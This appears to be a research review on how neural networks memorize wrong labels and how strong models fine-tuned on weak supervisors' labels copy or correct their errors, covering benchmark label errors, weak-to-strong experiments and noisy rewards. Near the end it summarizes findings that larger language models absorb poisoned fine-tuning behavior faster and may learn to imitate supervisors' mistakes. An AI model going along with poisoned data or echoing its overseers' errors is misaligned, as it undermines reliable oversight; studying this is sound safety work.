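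In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) did find memorization in the last layers. They trained networks made of a ResNet-18 or similar encoder followed by a small perceptron. The labels were entirely random, and data augmentation showed the network a freshly cropped, mirrored or recolored version of each image each time the image was used. All versions of an image kept the same random label.

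A test of the encoder classified each new image by a vote among the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar internal features. The table gives the accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training of the encoder | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% |

With augmentation, the encoder learned features that separated the true classes well, even though every label was random. The random labels became predictable only in the perceptron at the end of the network. Without augmentation, training on random labels made the features worse than those of an untrained network.

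Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this by the network's limited capacity. Augmentation produces more versions of the images than the network can memorize separately, so the network has to learn which versions come from the same photograph. Features that ignore cropping and color changes are also useful for recognizing objects. When the researchers gave each version its own random label and used enough versions, the network could not fit them all within 5,000 epochs.

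The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Voting on a layer's features shows where the wrong label becomes readable, while restoring a layer's earlier weights shows whether the network needs that layer's later training to produce the label. The studies also used different amounts of label noise, with 90% of the labels correct in Maini and colleagues' experiments.

Where a network memorizes wrong labels matters when someone reuses part of it. An encoder trained on random labels with augmentation could be useful for a new task after its last layers are replaced, even though the original network's answers were worthless. Without augmentation, replacing the last layers wouldn't help much. Networks trained on the same random labels also disagree on unseen images, so their wrong answers there depend partly on their random starting weights.

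### Systematic errors in larger image models

When wrong labels follow a subtle pattern, a larger network may be more likely to repeat them on new inputs. Suppose annotators labeled 1,000 photographs of trucks, including 100 pickups, and called 60 of the pickups "automobile" and everything else "truck". A small network that can't tell pickups from other trucks will learn to answer "truck" for all of them. A larger network can recognize pickups, and since most of them are labeled "automobile", it learns to give that answer for every pickup. On 1,000 new photographs with the same mix of trucks and labeling errors, the larger network would match more of the annotators' labels than the small one (960 versus 940) but classify fewer photographs correctly (900 versus 1,000).

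| Network | Agreement with the given labels | Agreement with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 94% | 100% |
| Large | 96% | 90% |

Someone who only had the given labels would choose the larger network, although it makes more mistakes.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, report this kind of reversal in real models. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets, with 0.54% wrong in CIFAR-10, 5.83% in the ImageNet validation set and 5.85% in CIFAR-100. If the training sets contain similar shares of errors, this fits the suspicion that label noise is why a ResNet overfitted harmfully on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Label errors may also have contributed to the double-descent peak that appears on CIFAR-100 without added noise.

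Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 ImageNet images with doubtful labels and showed each to five paid workers. For 1,428 images, most workers rejected the given label and chose the one the network predicted. The researchers then ranked 34 pretrained models on these images, first by agreement with the original wrong labels and then with the corrected ones.

| Model | Rank on the original labels | Rank on the corrected labels |
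|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 1 | 29 |
| Xception | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 34 | 1 |

The models had not trained on these images, so they must have learned patterns that led to the same mistakes. On the full validation set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking, because the mislabeled images were only about 3% of the total. Northcutt and colleagues found the same trend among 13 CIFAR-10 models, but based on only 18 corrected images.

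The method used to select the ImageNet images probably exaggerates the reversal. It was unlikely to flag an image if the ResNet-50 predicted its wrong label. The corrected labels were also the ResNet-50's suggestions, which favors models that make similar predictions, such as ResNet-18. In a separate check of 1,000 unflagged images, experts found a clear labeling mistake in 3.2%. At that rate, all the unflagged images would contain about 1,400 more mistakes, so the ranking may have left out around half of the mistakes, including most of those that ResNet-50 repeats.

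Northcutt and colleagues also calculate that ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 on correct labels if originally mislabeled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. The two models would be equally accurate at 9% only if ResNet-18's lead on the mislabeled images were about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the rest. ResNet-50 usually leads by about 6 percentage points on ImageNet, so ResNet-18 would need a lead of about 60 points. A lead that large is hard to reconcile with ResNet-50 ranking second on the mislabeled images, so the 9% figure is doubtful.

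Even if the reversal is real, size may not be the cause. The models differ in design as well as capacity, and researchers may have chosen the designs and settings of newer models because they scored well on the uncorrected validation labels. Northcutt and colleagues leave open how much each factor contributes. A clearer test would train one design at several widths and compare the results on mislabeled images that people found without help from any similar network.

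## What follows for fine-tuning capable models on flawed labels

People and other models supply the labels for fine-tuning, and some of those labels are wrong. If larger models memorize wrong labels faster, more capable models might end up copying more of their supervisors' mistakes. The argument for this worry has four premises:

1. Larger models fit arbitrary labels in fewer steps.
2. Labels from people and weaker models contain errors.
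3. Fine-tuning lasts long enough for a model to fit those errors.
4. A model that has fitted the errors repeats them on new inputs.

The conclusion is that more capable students will copy more of their supervisors' errors.

Experiments on random labels, modular addition and random strings support the claim about arbitrary labels, at least with ordinary training settings and up to a limit. But supervisors' errors usually follow patterns, so they aren't arbitrary. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion only follows if training stops after a large student has fitted the errors and before a small one has. If training continues until students of every size have fitted every error, they all copy the errors equally, however fast they learned them.

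### Errors in fine-tuning labels

The noise rate varies widely between datasets. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with the database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and another verified them, and they corrected 372 items, or 62%. Zhu and Kang chose BIRD because earlier studies had found errors in more than half of it, so this figure is not typical of human labels. Northcutt and colleagues' estimate for widely used test sets was far lower.

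Weak models can also be wrong very often. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to label ImageNet photographs for more capable students, and 43.4% of its labels were wrong. The effect of flawed labels depends on which examples are mislabeled as well as on how many.

### Supervising a strong student with a weak model

Burns and colleagues tested the argument's conclusion directly. To study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used small models in place of the people. Their language models all came from the GPT-4 family and shared a general design, but pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

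For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for part of the data and used its predictions as labels for another part. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on these weak labels and measured its accuracy against the correct labels. They also fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels to estimate the best accuracy it could reach, which they call the ceiling.

The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a person would prefer (reward modeling). For the language questions and the preferences, the weak labels were the supervisor's probabilities, so its less confident mistakes counted for less.

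The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches its ceiling has a PGR of 1. In one simple example, the AlexNet experiment, the students were linear classifiers trained on features from two image models that had learned from photographs without labels.

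| Student's features | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

For ViT-B/8, the calculation is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. This student ended up more accurate than the one with ResNet-50 features, but it fell 10.7 percentage points short of its ceiling, compared with 3.0 for the ResNet-50 student. A more capable student can therefore lose more accuracy to weak labels even when it ends up more accurate.

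In the main experiments, PGR depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR | Change with a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to more than 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

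Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, so they weren't simply copying their supervisors' labels. But fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors made some large chess students worse than they had been before.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that later studies still find a gap between models trained on a weak supervisor's labels and models trained on correct labels, and it proposes learning when to trust the supervisor. Burns and colleagues tried several other remedies, including a loss that rewards confident disagreement, a chain of supervisors of increasing size, and extra training on unlabeled text from the task.

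### Copying errors in less than one epoch

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs on the language questions, five on chess and one on reward modeling. The four-digit addition model and BERT both needed more than two epochs to start memorizing scattered errors, so one or two epochs of fine-tuning would probably leave many random errors unlearned.

A model can learn systematic label errors without seeing any example twice. In the reward-modeling task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch, because it was learning to predict the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.

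Burns and colleagues estimated how much better the students would have done if training had stopped at the best point. Performance gap recovered (PGR) would have been about 5 percentage points higher for reward modeling and 15 for the language questions. Finding that point requires correct labels, which someone relying on a weak supervisor wouldn't have. On the language questions, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of the possible gain.

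When student and supervisor were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training. This does not by itself show that larger students learn errors sooner, because a larger student also has more accuracy to lose. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time. A student that could reach 90% loses 20 percentage points if it learns to imitate the supervisor perfectly, while one that could reach 72% loses 2. Their accuracy curves would look very different even if both learned the supervisor's errors at the same speed.

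### Larger students agree less with supervisor errors

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. Agreement was high in all three kinds of task, and the students repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, and on the language questions this trend was especially strong where the supervisor was wrong. This is the opposite of what the argument implies. It surprised Burns and colleagues because the larger students had more capacity and the same training objective.

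They also say they didn't stop training early, but they report in the appendix that they did for the language questions, based on accuracy against the weak labels. Early stopping probably doesn't explain why agreement fell with student size, though, because it also fell on chess and reward modeling, where every run went to the end.

The result is consistent with larger models fitting training labels faster, because the agreement figures come from test questions the students had never trained on. A larger student could fit more of the wrong labels in its training set and still repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes on new questions, just as a network can memorize scattered errors without much harm to its other answers.

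Lower agreement also doesn't show that the weak labels influenced larger students less. On a yes-or-no question, agreeing with a wrong answer is the same as being wrong, so a model that knows more will agree less with the supervisor's errors, whatever it trained on. The invented figures below show the share of a supervisor's errors that two students repeat.

| Student | After training on correct labels | After training on weak labels | Increase |
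|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Large | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

The large student repeats fewer errors than the small one, but the weak labels account for more of the errors it does repeat. A fair test of copying would compare each student with the same model trained on correct labels, on only the questions the supervisor got wrong. PGR makes a similar comparison over all the questions. Its rise on the language tasks means larger students lost a smaller share of their possible improvement, though not necessarily fewer percentage points.

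Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Studies of distillation had similarly found that networks struggled to match another network's predictions even when they had enough capacity. A larger student may also start out more confident of the right answer, as in the "Canberra" example.

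Fine-tuning on weak labels doesn't erase what a student model learned in pretraining. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear classifiers on the models' internal features. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on models that had only been pretrained and 78% on models that had also been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the features, even though the students' own answers were less accurate than the classifiers'.

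### Error patterns at the same noise rate

If students copy errors by learning rules, two sets of labels with the same accuracy can have very different effects. To test this, Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match a weak model's error rate. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, or on the shortest. In two others, they flipped labels on the questions where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, or where it was most confidently right.

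PGR varied widely between the versions. The students also learned the errors at different stages of training.

| Questions with wrong labels | Typical course of training |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong | The student often generalized well at first, then learned the weak model's errors |
| Random ones | Accuracy often improved throughout |
| The longest ones | The student learned the errors much sooner |

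Errors tied to length are easier to learn because a single rule can fit them all. Suppose that out of 10,000 questions, the longest 2,500 have wrong labels. The rule is then to reverse the answer whenever the question is long. Every wrong label pushes the student toward that rule, and no long question has a correct label to oppose it.

If the wrong labels are random, only about 625 of them, give or take 20, fall among the longest 2,500 questions. The other 1,875 long questions have correct labels, so reversing the answers to all the long questions would make the fit worse. The same is true of nearly any other large group the student might recognize. The student can fit random errors only by memorizing individual questions, which takes longer.

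A weak model's errors lie somewhere between these extremes. They cluster on questions that are hard for it, but the rule separating those questions from the rest is more complicated than a length cutoff.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues combined systematic and random errors. They took labels from a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly and randomly flipped some of them. The student's accuracy was close to that of the original labels, so the student had filtered out most of the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

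This weakens the argument that larger students will copy more errors because they memorize faster. The evidence that size speeds up fitting is strongest for arbitrary labels, but scattered errors of that kind often do little harm on new inputs. Errors that follow a simple pattern are the most likely to spread, and students of any size may learn these quickly. Size could matter more for subtle patterns that a small student can't recognize at all.

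### When a student corrects its supervisor

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes. Wrongly labeled examples need to have many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same film review. The student also has to be robust, meaning that it usually gives neighbors the same answer. Fitting a mistake would then make it get some of the correctly labeled neighbors wrong.

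For a task with two possible answers, consider all the examples that have the same correct answer. Let α be the share of them with wrong labels, w the share of labels that the student disagrees with, and b the share of the wrong labels that it corrects. Its true error is

e = w + α(1 − 2b)

The formula subtracts the corrected labels, αb, from the disagreements w because the student is right on them, and adds the uncorrected ones, α(1 − b), because it repeats the supervisor's errors there. A student that fits every label has w = 0 and b = 0, so its error is α, the same as its supervisor's.

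Lang and colleagues use a number c, called the expansion, to put a lower bound on b. Suppose the student is right and robust on a share g of the correctly labeled examples. If g isn't too small, at least a share c × g of the wrongly labeled examples have a neighbor in that group. The student gives each of these examples the same answer as its neighbor, so it gets them right too, and b is at least c × g.

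They tried this on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. The table covers the reviews the supervisor labeled and shows the worst result from five training runs.

| Correct answer | Wrong labels (α) | Expansion (c) | Disagreement with labels (w) | Limit on the student's error | Actual error |
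|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.848 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.497 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student had less than half the supervisor's error on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones, where the expansion was lower. According to the formula, it corrected roughly 86% of the wrong labels on negative reviews and 41% on positive ones. The limits aren't guaranteed, because Lang and colleagues estimated the expansion with a quick search that could have missed a lower value.

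The choice of student model matters as much as the labels. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could give "incredible" a positive weight, "horrible" a negative one and every other word zero. It would fit all the labels and so correct none of their errors.

The theory gives no reason to expect more flexible students to correct more mistakes. The expansion is the lowest value over all the functions a student could learn, so adding functions can lower it but never raise it. A student that can tell a mislabeled review from its paraphrases can also fit the wrong label without changing its other answers. This weakens the guarantee for flexible students, but it doesn't show that they correct fewer mistakes in practice.

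Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, reach a related result for students that learn a linear function of fixed features by minimizing squared error, with unlimited labels. Such a student inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Its total error is

student's error = inherited part of the supervisor's error + error the student would make with correct labels

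In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. This could happen if the supervisor error has two parts, of size 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. If the student can represent only the small part, its error is 1 + 2 = 3, and if it can represent only the large part, its error is 4 + 2 = 6.

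A student that can represent everything would have no error if trained on correct labels, but trained on the supervisor's labels it would inherit the supervisor's whole error of 5, compared with 3 for the more limited student. In this setting, extra capacity can lead to more copying, as feared. But the result assumes unlimited weak labels, and Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their students on a limited number.

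### The number of weak labels

A student with few weak labels can't fully learn its supervisor's behavior, which may partly explain why it does better than the supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a linear student with the same capacity as its supervisor. Both train until they fit their labels perfectly. The student still does better if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. With too few, it learns too little of the true pattern, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise.

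They also study students with more features than the supervisor. How much of the supervisor's error these students inherit depends on whether labels or features are scarcer. When labels are scarcer, the student improves on its supervisor only within a limited range of label counts. When features are scarcer, the student improves only if it has more than a certain number of features, and adding labels helps. A wider student can therefore inherit more or less of its supervisor's error, depending on how much data it gets.

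*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on a teacher's outputs for 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. Students larger than the teacher outperformed it only when data was limited. With enough tokens, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. According to the paper, a larger student can represent whatever the teacher computes and will eventually match it after seeing enough of its outputs. Burns and colleagues likewise expect unlimited weak labels to produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

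Training length can have a similar effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) is a theoretical study of a two-layer network that learns from a linear one. It finds that when data are plentiful, the student corrects its labels early, but further training can then make it worse. The reward-modeling students showed the same pattern.

These studies suggest that the number of different labels matters as well as the length of fine-tuning. Repeated passes over a small set mainly give a student time to memorize individual errors, whereas with more labels from the same supervisor, it is more likely to learn the supervisor's recurring errors and repeat them on new inputs. Collecting more weak labels could therefore make a large student less accurate, even if it trains for only one epoch.

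### Wrong rewards and wrong reasoning

Models also learn from flawed labels in reinforcement learning. When answers can be checked automatically, a model writes several answers to a question, and a program compares each with a reference answer or runs tests on it. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. A wrong reference answer has a direct effect only if the model sometimes produces that answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model an answer it would never have given.

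Some earlier studies reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in one such dataset were correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, on the rest. It scored 8 to 10% lower than the same model trained on correct answers, and no higher than one rewarded only for using the required answer format.

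The wrong answers had come from the same model, so it already tended to produce them. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, and Zhu and Kang think training reinforced its existing mistakes. When they used random numbers as reference answers, the model became less accurate than it had been before training.

Human errors also reduced accuracy, by 5 to 12% across five models, when the models were trained on the original 600 BIRD items instead of the corrected ones. This range doesn't show whether model size mattered. Zhu and Kang used a different training system and LoRA for the large models, which would complicate any comparison with the smaller ones.

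The pattern of errors matters for rewards as well as labels. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, using unit tests to provide the reward. They reversed 10% of the test results in four ways. The scores are the average share of tests passed on new problems, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

| Test results reversed together | Final score |
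|---|---|
| None reversed | 0.884 |
| All results for all programs written for a problem | 0.883 |
| One test, for all programs written for a problem | 0.881 |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 |
| Each result independently | 0.852 |

Reversing every label for a problem did almost no harm because training compares the programs for each problem with each other. This flips the direction of that problem's update. At a 10% error rate, 10% of updates point the wrong way and cancel another 10%, so the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its strength before any limit on update size applies. Independent errors instead change the ranking of programs for the same problem. Some of the averaged results come from only two runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

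Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no fixed wrong label to memorize. In a more realistic experiment, they replaced the unit tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. The smaller judge was a weak supervisor, half the size of the model it was training, and that model scored well below what it could reach with accurate rewards. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number.

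For written reasoning, the kind of mistake may matter more than the number. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that language models tolerate many isolated slips, such as miscalculations, but are highly sensitive to logical errors that spoil all the later steps. An isolated slip resembles a random wrong label because the rest of the solution still follows the correct method, whereas a logical error that carries through gives the model a consistent but wrong method to learn.

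### Imitation by more capable models

The strongest evidence that flawed labels affect larger models more concerns behavior rather than accuracy. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy, et al., 2024) found that larger language models on average picked up undesirable behavior from fine-tuning data faster than smaller ones, with Gemma-2 as a likely exception. When a question has a right answer, a larger model often already knows it, which may keep the model from copying a wrong one. That knowledge may offer less protection against learning a consistent behavior that the model can easily produce.

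Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about future models. Their student models were not trained specifically to imitate small language models, whereas models trained on human text become very good at predicting what people will say. A highly capable model fine-tuned on human judgments might therefore learn to predict a person's judgment, mistakes included, instead of giving its own best answer.

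"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case by following every question with the weak supervisor's answer and asking the student what it thought. The student then only had to repeat that answer. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, so the students gained almost nothing over their supervisor. Even with the loss that rewards confident disagreement, PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

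A real student would have to predict its supervisor's answer, because the question wouldn't contain it. But the experiment shows that the students' earlier success depended on imitation being difficult. How easily a model can predict human mistakes may therefore matter more than how quickly it memorizes arbitrary labels.

Pretraining may also have made it unusually easy for the models to learn these tasks from weak labels. Burns and colleagues note that the training text probably contained questions much like those in their tests, along with good human answers. A model supervised on problems that no person can solve won't have seen correct answers in human text. The AlexNet experiment avoids part of this problem because the image models had never trained on classification labels. The students still recovered about half of the gap, but they were linear classifiers on fixed features, so the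 result may not hold when fine-tuning changes the whole model.
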